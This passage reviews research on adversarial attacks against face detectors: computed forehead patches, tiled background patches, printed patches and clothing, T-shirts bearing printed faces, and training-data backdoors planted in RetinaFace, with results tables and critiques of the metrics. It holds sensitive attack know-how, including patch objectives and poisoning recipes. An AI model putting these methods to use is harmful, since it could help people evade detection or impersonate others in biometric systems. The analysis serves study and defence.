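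The researchers pasted the square, resized to half the side of each face box, at the top centre, over the forehead. They then took the anchors that match the face in training, those with an IoU above 0.6, and adjusted the patch so that the scores of these anchors fell. If N anchors match and their scores are S₁ to S_N, the quantity to increase is

L = −(1/N) · (log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log S_N).

An anchor with a score of 0.99 contributes 0.01 to this average, one with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a score of 0.01 contributes 4.6. L therefore grows as the detector becomes less confident. The researchers repeated the adjustment over the training photographs for 100 rounds and then pasted the patch on the faces in the validation photographs.

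A face counts as hidden if its score falls below 0.99. Without any patch, the detector finds 73.4% of the easy faces at this threshold, 62.4% of the medium ones and 27.9% of the hard ones. The hard subset is therefore a poor measure of the attack, because the detector misses almost three quarters of those faces even without a patch. The figures below are for the easy subset unless stated otherwise.

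### Covering a face and computing a patch

Yang, Wei and colleagues compared the computed patch with ordinary images of the same size in the same place:

| What covers the forehead | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Photographs of a parachute, a lemon, a bottle and a banana | 98.9% to 99.1% | 51.8% to 55.2% |
| Photographs of three other faces | 51.8% to 98.4% | 30.2% to 39.5% |
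| Patch computed to lower the scores of the real face | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch computed to do this without creating false faces | 98.2% | 20.6% |

Covering the forehead with noise lowers recall by 18.5 points. Covering it with a lemon or a parachute has nearly the same effect, so what an ordinary covering shows hardly matters as long as it isn't a face. The computed patch hides the same part of the face as the noise and leaves the eyes and mouth just as visible, but recall falls by another 52.2 points. The extra loss therefore comes from what the pattern adds to the image, which lowers the detector's score for a face.

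Covering the forehead accounts for about a quarter of the total loss of 70.7 points. Someone who had tested this detector only with noise and everyday objects would have concluded that, with a forehead patch of this size, it still finds three quarters of the faces it normally finds.

The precision of 2.7% means that almost all the boxes the detector reports are false. On the whole validation set, the detector without the patch reports about 226 boxes for every 1,000 real faces, and nearly all of them are correct. With the patch it reports about 192, of which 14 are correct. (These counts follow from its precision and recall on the whole set, which are 99.4% and 22.5% without the patch and 7.3% and 1.4% with it.) The number of boxes falls only slightly, but most of them are now on the patches.

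### Why the patches look like faces

The patches look like faces to people, and the detector also classifies them as faces. Yang, Wei and colleagues computed patches starting from random noise, seven photographs of objects and scenes, and three photographs of faces, and a face-like pattern appeared every time. It also appeared when they changed the patch's size or position, and when they used three larger backbones, three other detector designs, or either half of the training photographs.

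The objective neither rewards nor penalizes a face on the patch. The patch is half as wide and half as high as the face it covers, so a box around the patch has an IoU of 0.25 with the box around the face. The objective includes only anchors that have an IoU above 0.6 with the face's box, so it ignores the score of a false face on the patch.

This explains why the pattern can become a face, but not why a face helps the attacker. Yang, Wei and colleagues point out that the patch has to lower the scores of many anchors at once, and suggest that an unconstrained search finds a face-like pattern. The detector's training may provide a more specific reason. An anchor counts as background if its IoU with every real face is below 0.4. A large anchor centred on a face half its width and height has an IoU of 0.25, so the detector learns to give large anchors a low score when they contain a small face.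 A small false face on the forehead may therefore lower the scores of the anchors around the real one.

The researchers did not test this explanation, but their control images fit it. In their results, the three face photographs made the detector miss about half of the easy faces it had found without them, far more than the lemon or the noise did, although the researchers conclude that pasting a photograph of a face onto a real face does not fool the detector. The computed patch reduced detection much more than any of the photographs, so resembling a face is only part of what makes it work.

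To hide a person without drawing attention to the patch, an attacker must also keep the patch's own score below the threshold. Yang, Wei and colleagues tried three objectives that do this. The simplest lowers the score of every box that scores above 0.5, wherever it is, and left recall at 25.5%. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring boxes lowered recall to 23.1%. The best considers only boxes that score above 0.5 and overlap either the face or the patch, which excludes unrelated parts of the background. It left recall at 20.6% with a precision of 98.2%.

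Recall with the best of these patches is 17.9 points higher than with the face-like patch, so avoiding false faces makes the attack weaker. Covering the face also accounts for more of the damage in this case, 18.5 of the 52.8 points lost.

### Size, position, missing parts and other detectors

The patches that avoid false faces lose their effect quickly as they shrink. These are the results for the best version:

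| Patch size, compared with the original | Recall | Position of the full-size patch | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.6% | Top of the face | 20.6% |
| 90% | 35.4% | Between top and middle | 15.3% |
| 80% | 46.7% | Middle | 14.8% |
| 70% | 55.9% | Between middle and bottom | 23.3% |
| 60% | 62.5% | Bottom | 39.0% |

At 70% of its original size, the computed patch does no more harm than plain noise at full size. Position matters less than size, except at the bottom of the face, where the patch is much weaker. Yang, Wei and colleagues report results for plain noise only at full size on the forehead, so that is the only position where the effect of the computed pattern can be separated from the effect of covering the face. A patch in the middle covers the nose and may do more damage simply by hiding more important features.

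When a third of the face-like patch was removed, recall was between 11.9% and 24.1%, depending on which part was missing. When half was removed, recall was between 30.6% and 47.4%. Half a patch covers only an eighth of the face box, but it still hid more faces than a whole patch of noise. Precision recovered to between 82.0% and 99.2%, probably because half the pattern no longer looked enough like a face to be reported as one.

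The noise control also gives a better idea of how much of a patch's effect transfers between detectors. Patches computed on SSD and RetinaNet, the two less closely related detectors in the transfer test described earlier, reduced the target's recall to about 29%. Noise alone reduced it to 54.9%, so the patterns account for 25 or 26 points of the drop, half of what a patch computed on the target itself achieves.

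The patches that avoid false faces transfer less well to detectors of the same design with a different backbone. Yang, Wei and colleagues computed them with the small ResNet-18 network and tested them on three larger ones:

| Backbone of the tested detector | No patch | Patch weighted towards high scores | Patch limited to boxes near the face or patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
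| ResNet-101 | 83.6% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.7% | 54.6% | 55.7% |

Recall falls by 27 to 36 points, but the paper reports no noise control for these detectors. If covering the forehead lowers their recall by 18.5 points, as it does for the original detector, the computed pattern accounts for only 9 to 17 points. A larger network may lose less recall from plain covering, in which case the pattern would account for more.

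### Why average precision misleads under attack

AP can overstate or understate an attack's effect because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack lowers every face's score equally and the faces still rank above the background, AP stays the same even if no face passes the detection threshold.

AP can also fall when an attack hides no one. Suppose a detector gives three faces scores of 0.999, 0.997 and 0.994, and an attacker adds a face-like patch to each without changing these scores. If the detector scores the patches at 0.998, 0.996 and 0.995, the ranking becomes face, patch, face, patch, patch, face. Precision at the three faces is then 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so AP falls to 0.72 even though every real face still scores above the threshold.

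AP does fall when an attack pushes faces below the background boxes, as the strongest noise attacks do. But a high AP does not show that an attack has failed, and a low one does not show that it has hidden anyone. Besides recall at their high threshold, Yang, Wei and colleagues therefore use a combined score,

F = (1 + β²) / (β²/precision + 1/recall),

averaged over all thresholds. A value of β below 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With β = 0.5 and the threshold at 0.99, the score is 0.77 without a patch, 0.24 with the best patch that avoids false faces, and 0.03 with the face-like one. At a single threshold, then, this score also rewards false faces, and a reader needs precision and recall separately to tell whether a patch has hidden people or added faces that do not exist.

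The threshold of 0.99 also makes the patch look stronger than it would in many systems. A camera that reports boxes scoring above 0.7 would find some of the faces counted as hidden here, but it would also report more false boxes.

### Patches away from the face

A patch can also affect a detector without touching the face, because each anchor's score depends on an area of the image larger than the face itself. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (Okano, Ito et al., 2024) studies such remote patches as a way to protect people's privacy in video meetings and press conferences. It identifies two obstacles to these attacks that are less of a problem with general detectors.

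A remote patch, which sits outside the face, is harder to use against a face detector than against a general object detector for two reasons. Face detectors must find tiny faces, so they rely on fine features that cover little of the image around each face. A remote patch has to be inside that small area to have an effect, which leaves few places to put it. Face detectors also have only one category. An attacker who wants to hide a dog from a general detector can push its score towards a similar category, such as cat. With a face detector, the only alternative to "face" is "background", which looks very different, and a remote patch cannot alter the face itself.

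To get around the limited area, Okano and colleagues repeated their patch like wallpaper over the whole background behind the person. They sized it to match the face and tried to push the detector's box off target. They compared this with two methods designed for general detectors, DPatch and a method by Lee and Kolter, each of which places one patch at a random position. All three attacked S3FD on two sets of images with frontal faces, one of people walking indoors and one of press conferences on YouTube:

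| Method | Walking: faces found (of 3,000) | Walking: false boxes | Press conferences: faces found (of 3,315) | Press conferences: false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 2,977 | 0 | 3,305 | 617 |
| Lee and Kolter | 2,967 | 38,235 | 3,287 | 26,866 |
| Okano and colleagues | 1,967 | 7 | 3,227 | 56 |

The methods designed for general detectors hid at most about 1% of the faces. Lee and Kolter's patch filled the images with false boxes, about 13 per walking image, but S3FD still found the real face in almost all of the images. The wallpaper hid 34% of the faces in the walking images and 3% in the press conferences.

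Okano and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to size, since the walking images contain many small faces, for which a small shift of the box can lower the IoU too far. But a shifted box would count as a false box, and there were only 7 of those for 1,033 lost faces, so S3FD must have reported nothing for nearly all of them. Another possible reason is that detectors rely more on the surroundings when a face is small, as Hu and Ramanan found, so changing the background does more harm.

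It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern. Okano and colleagues did not test a background of plain noise or an ordinary repeated print. S3FD still detected 1,993 of the walking faces with wallpaper computed on the press conferences, almost the same number as with wallpaper computed on the walking images, so matching the pattern to the images hardly mattered. The researchers also suspect that the optimisation barely progressed, because their objective was often zero in the early steps.

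They repeated the test with two other detectors. On the walking images, RetinaFace found 1,947 of the 3,000 faces and MTCNN found 513. The 3,000 faces counted as real were those that S3FD had found in the original images, and MTCNN, an older and weaker detector, may have missed many of them even without the wallpaper. On the press conferences, all three detectors found at least 94% of the faces.

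Okano and colleagues report an AP of 1.0 for MTCNN in the test where it found 17% of the faces. This is impossible under the WIDER FACE rules, since AP cannot exceed recall. They must have ranked only the boxes that the detector reported and ignored the faces without a box. Missed faces do not lower an AP computed this way, which is presumably why the researchers also list the counts.

### Printed patches in front of a camera

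A printed patch has to work despite variation in the printing, the lighting, the camera and the wearer's movement. The standard remedy is to compute the patch on many photographs that vary in these ways, so that it works on average rather than in one exact view.

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, used this method to attack only the first of MTCNN's three networks, because a face that the first network rejects never reaches the other two. The patches were black-and-white prints worn on the cheeks or on a surgical mask. In videos taken at several distances, MTCNN missed the face much more often with the patches than without. The paper gives these results only as a graph. The patches did not work well on people whose photographs the researchers had not used to compute them.

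Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, attacked commercial systems whose inner workings they did not know. They computed patches on three public face detectors together, then tested them with 17 volunteers on the built-in camera apps of a laptop and four phones, a photo editor, a payment app and a surveillance camera. Each test compared a bare face, a face with random patches and a face with computed patches. The systems detected faces with any of ten kinds of random patch but missed faces with the computed patches.

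This is the same control that Yang, Wei and colleagues used, and it gives a clearer result. Their noise patch hid a quarter of the faces that the detector normally found, while the random patches here hid none. The faces were close to the camera and probably far above any threshold, so ordinary covering did not matter. For the commercial systems, however, Ma and colleagues show example pictures and do not report how often the patches worked. Their numbers come from tests on research detectors, including this count of video frames:

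| Distance from the camera | Frames | Frames in which the detector found the face |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, with patches | 575 | 3 |
| 60 cm, with patches | 645 | 11 |
| 90 cm, with patches | 352 | 19 |
| All three distances, without patches | 647 | 647 |

The share of frames with a detected face rose from 0.5% to 5.4% as the distance from the camera increased from 30 to 90 cm. A patch farther away covers fewer pixels, and the camera loses the pattern's fine detail. Smaller patches also lost most of their effect quickly. The patches lowered the confidence of six newer face detectors that were not used to compute them, including RetinaFace and SCRFD, although two of the six were somewhat less affected in good light.

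The patches disabled face unlock on three phones that rely on an ordinary camera but not on an iPhone, because the iPhone measures the shape of the face with projected infrared dots. Ma and colleagues computed each set of patches from photographs of its wearer, so these results do not show that a single patch would work for everyone.

VIPatch, a 2026 attack on detectors that combine a normal camera with an infrared one, pairs a printed face mask with a sticker resembling a bandage. According to the summary in InsightFace's *July 2026 Face Detection Papers* (2026), it succeeded in 97.27% of physical tests on two combined systems, built on YOLOv8-Face and MTCNN. Its success rate fell to 80.29% against visible-light detection in very bright light. The summary mentions no test with a plain mask covering the same part of the face. The effect of such a mask would need to be subtracted from the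 attack's, as Yang, Wei and colleagues did with a noise patch.

### Patches against person detectors

Most research on patches against general detectors targets the "person" category. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap a person, and that a patch has to suppress them all. A large face that matches many anchors is therefore no harder to hide in this respect than a person.

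Wu and colleagues computed their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs and pasted them over each person's torso, leaving the face, hands and legs visible. Their objective penalises high scores anywhere in the image, so the closest equivalent in the face experiments is the patch that avoids false faces. They also used plain patches as controls, which makes it possible to set the two studies side by side:

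| Detector and target | No patch | Random patch | Patch computed on this detector | Share kept with random patch | Share kept with computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wei and colleagues' detector, faces (recall) | 73.4% | 54.9% | 20.6% | 75% | 28% |
| YOLOv2, persons (AP) | 63.6% | 52.0% | 10.7% | 82% | 17% |
| YOLOv3, persons (AP) | 81.6% | 70.0% | 17.8% | 86% | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN with one feature map, persons (AP) | 78.7% | 53.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 31% |
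| Faster R-CNN with several feature maps, persons (AP) | 82.2% | 59.8% | 23.5% | 73% | 29% |

The face detector's results fall within the range of the person detectors' results in both of the last columns, so it is neither clearly better at ignoring a random patch nor clearly harder to defeat with a computed one. But the face figures are recall at a strict threshold, while the person figures are AP, which has weaknesses as a measure under attack. The patches also cover different parts of their targets. The table therefore rules out a very large advantage for face detectors, but not a moderate one.

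No published study appears to compute the same kind of patch for a face detector and a general detector and score both on the same photographs by the same rule. Okano and colleagues come closest. They used two methods from general detection on the face detector S3FD, but did not run them on a general detector under the same conditions. Yang, Wei and colleagues state that face detectors are harder to attack because they can find faces as small as 6 by 6 pixels, but they did not test this by attacking a general detector.

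In another experiment, Wu and colleagues placed patches on objects from all 20 categories of PASCAL VOC. A plain grey patch lowered the AP for aeroplanes from 77.5% to 3.0%, and a patch computed to hide people lowered it to 2.0%, so nearly all of the drop came from covering the aeroplane. For television sets, the grey patch lowered AP only from 75.4% to 61.8%, while the computed patch lowered it to 12.4%. Because the effect of the same plain patch varies so much between categories, general detectors have no single level of tolerance to compare with that of face detectors.

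How well patches transferred between person detectors depended on the direction. A patch computed on YOLOv2 lowered the AP of the Faster R-CNN with several feature maps to 21.5%, slightly lower than that detector's own patch did. But a patch computed on the Faster R-CNN with one feature map lowered YOLOv3's AP only to 57.6%, which is only 8 points below the result for a plain grey patch (65.6%).

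Wu and colleagues then printed the patches on posters. In 630 photographs of people holding them, the patches still worked, but less well than in the digital tests. Holding the best poster upside down removed most of its effect, so the detector was responding to the specific pattern and not just to a busy poster. To find out why the printed patches were weaker, the researchers photographed paper cut-outs of people wearing small paper patches. These patches worked only slightly better than the posters, so the researchers attributed the drop mainly to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

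Clothing was harder still because fabric folds. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. Measuring by AP made the shirts look more effective, because the detector often drew several partial boxes on the same person, and the extra boxes lowered AP even when the person was still detected.

Later physical attacks succeed more often under the conditions they were designed for. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used cold patches to hide pedestrians from YOLOv3 in infrared images. The attack succeeded in 92.59% of physical tests overall, and in every test between 4.8 and 6.0 metres. At 8.4 metres, where the pedestrian is smaller in the image, it succeeded more than 85% of the time.

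### Clothing on sale in 2026

Several companies now sell clothes with patterns intended to confuse cameras. Many advertise protection from "facial recognition", but their technical claims are often about other systems. According to Tuccille, in *Privacy-Minded Fashion Aims To Baffle Facial Recognition*, the Italian company Cap_able says its T-shirt disrupts "object recognition software" so that it doesn't identify the wearer as a person, which describes a person detector rather than a face detector. Other products do target the face, including sunglasses that reflect or block infrared light and a coat with infrared lamps that overwhelm the camera, but these don't use adversarial patches.

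The security specialist Bill Swearingen sells patterns under the name noRecognition. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes a car wrapped in one of them, which he showed at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. The article is mainly about Flock cameras, which read licence plates. Swearingen says his patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms, but he has published few technical details, and the article does not identify which of the 11, if any, were face detectors.

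A patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered, so for a face detector it is a remote patch. Okano and colleagues' results suggest that such a patch would have little effect, particularly on large, nearby faces, of which even a pattern covering the whole background hid only 3%. A face detector may therefore still find the face of someone whose shirt hides them from a person detector running on the same video. Neither article reports a test of these products on a face detector.

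Attacks can also target face recognition separately. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed a patch on a phone screen held near the mouth. The camera still detected a face but no longer recognised the enrolled user. A product could therefore defeat any one of face recognition, person detection and face detection while leaving the other two working.

Tuccille also cites a test by the journalist Kari Paul, in which a garment did confuse face recognition software. Paul warned that changes in the algorithms can quickly make a working pattern less effective. Similarly, in the research, patches that hid a face or a person from the detector they were computed on usually had much less effect on a different detector.

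## False faces: printed images and backdoors

A face detector can also make the opposite error and report a face where there is no living person's face. To find small, tilted and half-covered faces, a detector has to accept weaker evidence, so it may also mistake a clenched hand or a wall clock for a face. Some of the patches in the previous section were detected as faces, but an attacker can cause the same error without computing anything, by printing a photograph of a face.

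### Choosing a threshold

Most false faces score lower than most real ones, so the threshold determines how many real faces a system misses and how many false ones it accepts. Suppose a camera films 100 real faces, some behind scarves, along with many clocks, hands and bags. The invented figures below show both errors at three thresholds, and the last two columns weight each error by how bad it is. A company that blurs faces before publishing a video might treat a missed face as ten times as bad as a false one, while the operator of an automatic gate might treat a false face as five times as bad as a missed one.

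| Threshold | Real faces missed | False faces reported | Cost for the blurring company | Cost for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 1 | 301 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 6 | 126 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 130 |

The company should use 0.5 and the gate 0.9, although both have the same detector. On real photographs, false boxes rise steeply as a detector finds the last few faces, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues' detector showed.

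Moving the threshold helps only if real and false faces have different scores. A clock usually scores lower than a face, but a good print of a face may not.

### Faces printed on T-shirts

For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues generated 100 faces of people who do not exist and printed each on a white T-shirt. Eight volunteers wore the shirts, with at least two people wearing each one. They posed in eight ways: facing the camera, looking left, right, up and down, stretching the shirt, wearing a face mask, and covering their face with their hands. This produced 1,608 images, 201 for each pose.

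The researchers ran three detectors on the images: RetinaFace, MTCNN and dlib, an older open-source toolkit. Averaged over the three, the detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time in every pose. The wearer's own face was another matter:

| Pose | Wearer's face, RetinaFace | Wearer's face, MTCNN | Wearer's face, dlib | Printed face, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
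| Looking left | 100% | 100% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Looking up | 100% | 99% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Wearing a mask | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 99.8% |
| Hands over the face | 11.9% | 10.4% | 0.5% | 99.2% |

When wearers covered their faces with their hands, the printed face was usually the only one left to detect, though RetinaFace still found the real face in 24 of the 201 images. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* also lists masks and tilted heads as ways to make the attack succeed, but the figures give little support for this. RetinaFace found every masked or tilted face, MTCNN missed only a few, and even dlib found about nine in ten.

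Tolerance of occlusion makes this attack harder. If the detector still finds the wearer's face behind a mask, the system has two faces to choose from, and Ibsen and colleagues point out that it may then take another photograph or call a member of staff. A system that keeps only the highest-scoring face is more vulnerable. On a scale adjusted for each detector, dlib gave masked wearers an average score of 0.17 and the faces on their shirts 0.56. RetinaFace gave both an average of 0.98, so no threshold would reliably separate the printed face from the real one.

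The shirts also worked better than Wu and colleagues' patterned sweatshirts, where folds in the fabric were a problem. All three face detectors found the printed face in every image of a stretched shirt, perhaps because they had learned to find real faces in many shapes. But the test conditions were easy, with large, brightly lit faces and a wearer standing in front of a plain white wall. The reported rates also exclude detections of implausible size, so the study does not show how often the detectors reported other false faces.

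Ibsen and colleagues cropped the faces printed on the shirts and passed them to two recognition systems, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product, both set to wrongly match one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. When the system had stored the same image that was on the shirt, as it might if the attacker copied it from a stolen passport, 98.9% of the printed faces matched on ArcFace and 99.6% on the commercial product. When it had stored other images of the same invented person, 92.7% and 96.7% matched. These tests assume that the detector has already sent the recognition system the printed face and not the wearer's, so the attacker's main obstacle is hiding the real face.

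Many recognition systems add a liveness check, which tries to tell a living face from a print or a screen. The best check that Ibsen and colleagues tried wrongly accepted about 12.5% of the shirts when set to wrongly reject the same share of real people. One network did slightly worse with a depth camera than with colour alone. The researchers suggest that people stood at a different distance from the camera than in the network's training images.

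The detection results date from November 2022. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reprints them and adds a check that compares the positions of faces and bodies. Biometric Update's article is about this later paper.

### Planting a false face in training

Unlike a printed face, which fools an unmodified detector, a backdoor changes the detector itself, so that it behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in RetinaFace.

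They assume an attacker who can alter part of the training data, for example because the detector's owner pays an outside company to collect photographs or train the model. The attacker adds the trigger to some photographs and changes their annotations. Inside the area of the trigger, each pixel becomes

new value = α × trigger value + (1 − α) × original value,

where α sets how solid the trigger looks. With α = 0.3, a trigger value of 200 over an original value of 100 gives 60 + 70 = 130, so the photograph still shows through.

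Le Roux and colleagues planted false faces by putting a trigger at a random place in a training photograph and adding an annotation that labelled it as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trigger was either a faint wave pattern or a noisy square with a blue border. Training then rewards the detector for reporting the trigger as a face, just as it does for a real one.

Their second backdoor makes the detector misplace a face's landmarks without changing where it detects the face. Before recognition, a system uses the landmarks to rotate and scale each face so that the eyes are always in the same place. The researchers put triggers on real faces and rotated the annotated landmarks by 30 degrees, so that the detector would learn to misplace them whenever the trigger was present.

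They trained RetinaFace on WIDER FACE with two backbones, the small MobileNetV2 and the larger ResNet-50, and tested it on photographs of celebrities. In the models below, 5% of the training photographs carried a trigger, or roughly 640 images:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Success, MobileNetV2 | Success, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False face | Square | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| False face | Wave pattern | 92.3% | 95.4% |
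| Shifted landmarks | Square | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Shifted landmarks | Wave pattern | 92.0% | 98.3% |

On photographs without a trigger, the backdoored detectors had an AP of 97.9% to 98.6%, compared with 98.2% and 98.5% for clean ones, so an owner who tested only on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor.

The success rate for false faces is the AP on the triggers, so it does not show how many false faces would pass a given threshold. The success rate for landmarks is the share of faces whose predicted landmarks are closer to the false positions than to the true ones. A face whose predicted landmarks are rotated by just over 15 degrees could therefore count as a success, although the attacker wanted 30.

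These are also the best models from a range of settings. When only 1% of the photographs were altered, the false-face backdoor became much weaker if the trigger was small or faint. The landmark backdoor failed at 1% in every setting but one, where it reached 58.1%. When 10% were altered, a different change to the landmarks, swapping the left eye with the left corner of the mouth, worked on 78.1% of faces.

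### What reaches the recognition stage

A falsely detected face helps an impostor only if the later stages accept it. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of backdoors on complete recognition systems. They combined two face detectors, two liveness checks and five recognition models into 20 systems, each with a backdoor in only one of its models.

The attack needs an accomplice, an insider who registers with the system while showing the trigger. Anyone who later shows the same trigger may then match the insider's record. An outsider cannot use it to impersonate a person who registered normally. The researchers multiplied the success rates of the three stages to estimate how often a trigger gets through. These are the results for one system with a backdoor in its detector, a RetinaFace built on the small MobileNetV1:

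| Backdoor and trigger | Detected | Passed the liveness check | Different people matched | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted landmarks, square | 99.6% | 35.2% | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Shifted landmarks, wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| False face, square | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| False face, wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |

Le Roux and colleagues describe the figures for the liveness check as false acceptances. That is right for the false faces, which are only patterns, but not for the landmark backdoors, which they tested on photographs of live people. The check should accept live people, and it accepted 96% of them when there was no trigger. The 97.6% in the second row is therefore normal, and the 35.2% in the first row means the check rejected most of the live people who carried the square.

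Shifted landmarks make the system confuse different people at the matching stage. Other tests in the same paper help separate the effect of the shift from that of the trigger. With a clean detector and recognition model, a small square on the face made different people match only 2.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the landmarks were shifted. A recognition model trained only on upright faces probably represents misaligned ones similarly. The wave pattern made different people match 89.6% of the time even with a clean detector, so the detector's backdoor added little. These comparisons are rough because the clean-detector tests used a liveness check with a backdoor and photographs of prints and screens instead of live people.

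The product also includes the pass rates for detection and the liveness check only once, although both the insider and the later impostor must pass them. For the square with shifted landmarks, requiring both people to pass on their first attempt would lower the overall rate from 28.9% to about 10%.

The researchers printed the square triggers on white paper and tested them in front of a camera. The false-face trigger worked reliably. They report that more than 95% of attempts got through the whole system, but do not give the number of attempts. The landmark backdoor was unstable, with the predicted points flickering between the true and false positions, and they did not calculate a rate. Another of their physical tests suggests that results from a single session can overstate how well an attack works. A sticky note used as the trigger for a backdoor in the recognition model worked about 70%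 of the time when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% of the time when they were taken on different days.

### Checking for a planted backdoor

Le Roux and colleagues recommend running a second, independently trained detector and comparing the results, since a separate model is unlikely to have learned the same trigger. They also suggest applying simple rules about the layout of a face, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose, and scanning the model for backdoors with existing tools. They did not test any of these measures on their own attacks.

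The layout rule would catch the swap of eye and mouth, but probably not the rotation. On a typical frontal face, turning the landmarks by 30 degrees still leaves both eyes above the nose, and tilting the head produces the same arrangement. A second detector could reveal the rotation, because it would place the landmarks correctly.

However, a system that required both detectors to agree would miss some real people, since dlib missed 8% of the masked faces that RetinaFace found in Ibsen and colleagues' tests. It would also help little against the T-shirts, because both detectors reported the printed faces.

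Le Roux and colleagues tested a defence against backdoors in recognition models. It removes the ten identities that the model learns fastest early in training, because a planted identity is usually among them. This stopped the backdoor in several models with little loss of accuracy. The method does not carry over directly to face detectors, which have no identities to remove.

### Backdoors in general detectors

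The false-face backdoor adapts a method from *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which planted backdoors in two general detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. With 10% of the training images altered, a tiny trigger produced a false "person" between 95.4% and 98.3% of the time. Le Roux and colleagues report similar rates for false faces, but the figures are not directly comparable because *BadDet* counted boxes with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5.

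More than 95% of the false persons had a confidence above 0.98, so raising the threshold would remove few of them without also removing many real people. After further training on clean photographs, the trigger still worked 93.8% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 92.1% on YOLOv3. If face detectors behave the same way, adapting a downloaded model to one's own photographs would not protect against a backdoor already in it.

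A trigger can make a general detector misclassify an object. In face detectors, attackers can also target the landmarks, which most general detectors don't predict. Chan and colleagues also trained a detector to miss people, which worked 55.3% to 80.0% of the time and was harder to teach the detector than detecting a false person. Neither of Le Roux and colleagues' papers tests a backdoor that hides a face.

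The trigger's position also matters. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector with the trigger always in the same position. The detector reported a false object every time the trigger appeared there, but only 27.4% of the time on average across positions in the image. Chan and colleagues, and Le Roux and colleagues, avoid this weakness by placing their false-object triggers at random positions during training. *BadDet+* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of backdoors in general detectors for not checking whether triggers still work at other sizes and positions.

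*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no access to the inside of the model. It damages each image in 45 different ways, repairs the copies with an image generator and keeps only objects that the detector finds repeatedly. Triggers usually do not survive this, but real objects do. On two general detectors, false objects appeared between 65.1% and 99.8% of the time before the defence and never afterwards. When the trigger was a sticker of a toy ball, however, between 6.7% and 29.2% of the false objects remained. Zeng, Duan and colleagues did not test face detectors, and their method would probably not remove a face on a T-shirt, because detectors recognise it by the same features as a real one.

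## Does tolerance of occlusion protect against an attacker?

An adversarial patch covers part of a face, and so does a surgical mask. Since face detectors find nearly all masked faces in ordinary photographs, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. A face detector loses little accuracy when something covers part of a face.
2. An attacker with a patch can change only part of a face.
3. Therefore the attacker gains little.

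*IPG* (2025), a paper on training detectors with adversarial patches, suggests that a model that has become robust to common occlusions may also be harder to attack with a patch. Yang, Wei and colleagues write that face detectors are insensitive to occlusion, but that much remains unknown about how they respond to adversarial patches.

Both premises are roughly true, at least for masks and small patches. But the first premise is about average tolerance of the masks, hands and scarves that ordinarily cover faces, while the conclusion is about an attacker who searches for the covering most likely to defeat the detector.

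### The average covering and the worst one

A test on masked faces estimates a detector's average recall across the coverings in the photographs, weighted by how often each one occurs, but an attacker looks for the covering with the lowest recall.

Average recall across coverings is a poor guide to the minimum. If one covering in a billion hid every face, average recall would fall by no more than a billionth. A test with 1,000 random coverings would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a harmful one.

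There are enough possible patches for some to defeat a detector that tolerates most occlusion. Yang, Wei and colleagues compute patches of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 49,152 values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible patches has more than 118,000 digits. An attacker with a copy of the model does not have to search through them, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each value.

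Training for occlusion usually improves only average performance. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) introduced a common method that covers a random rectangle of each training image with random values or a single colour. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this lowered a classifier's error rate from 5.17% to 4.31%. The classifier also lost accuracy more slowly as the researchers covered more of each test image. But the method doesn't choose the contents of the rectangles to defeat the network, so the training includes few coverings like those an attacker would choose.

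Recent experiments outside face detection compare ordinary and computed patches directly. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) attacks systems that search a collection for other pictures of the same person. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) attacks a detector that finds vehicles from above. Both report mean average precision:

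| Test | No patch | Ordinary patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face re-identification, first test | 90% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Face re-identification, second test | 72% | 68% | 0.4% |
| Vehicles, patch on the vehicle | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
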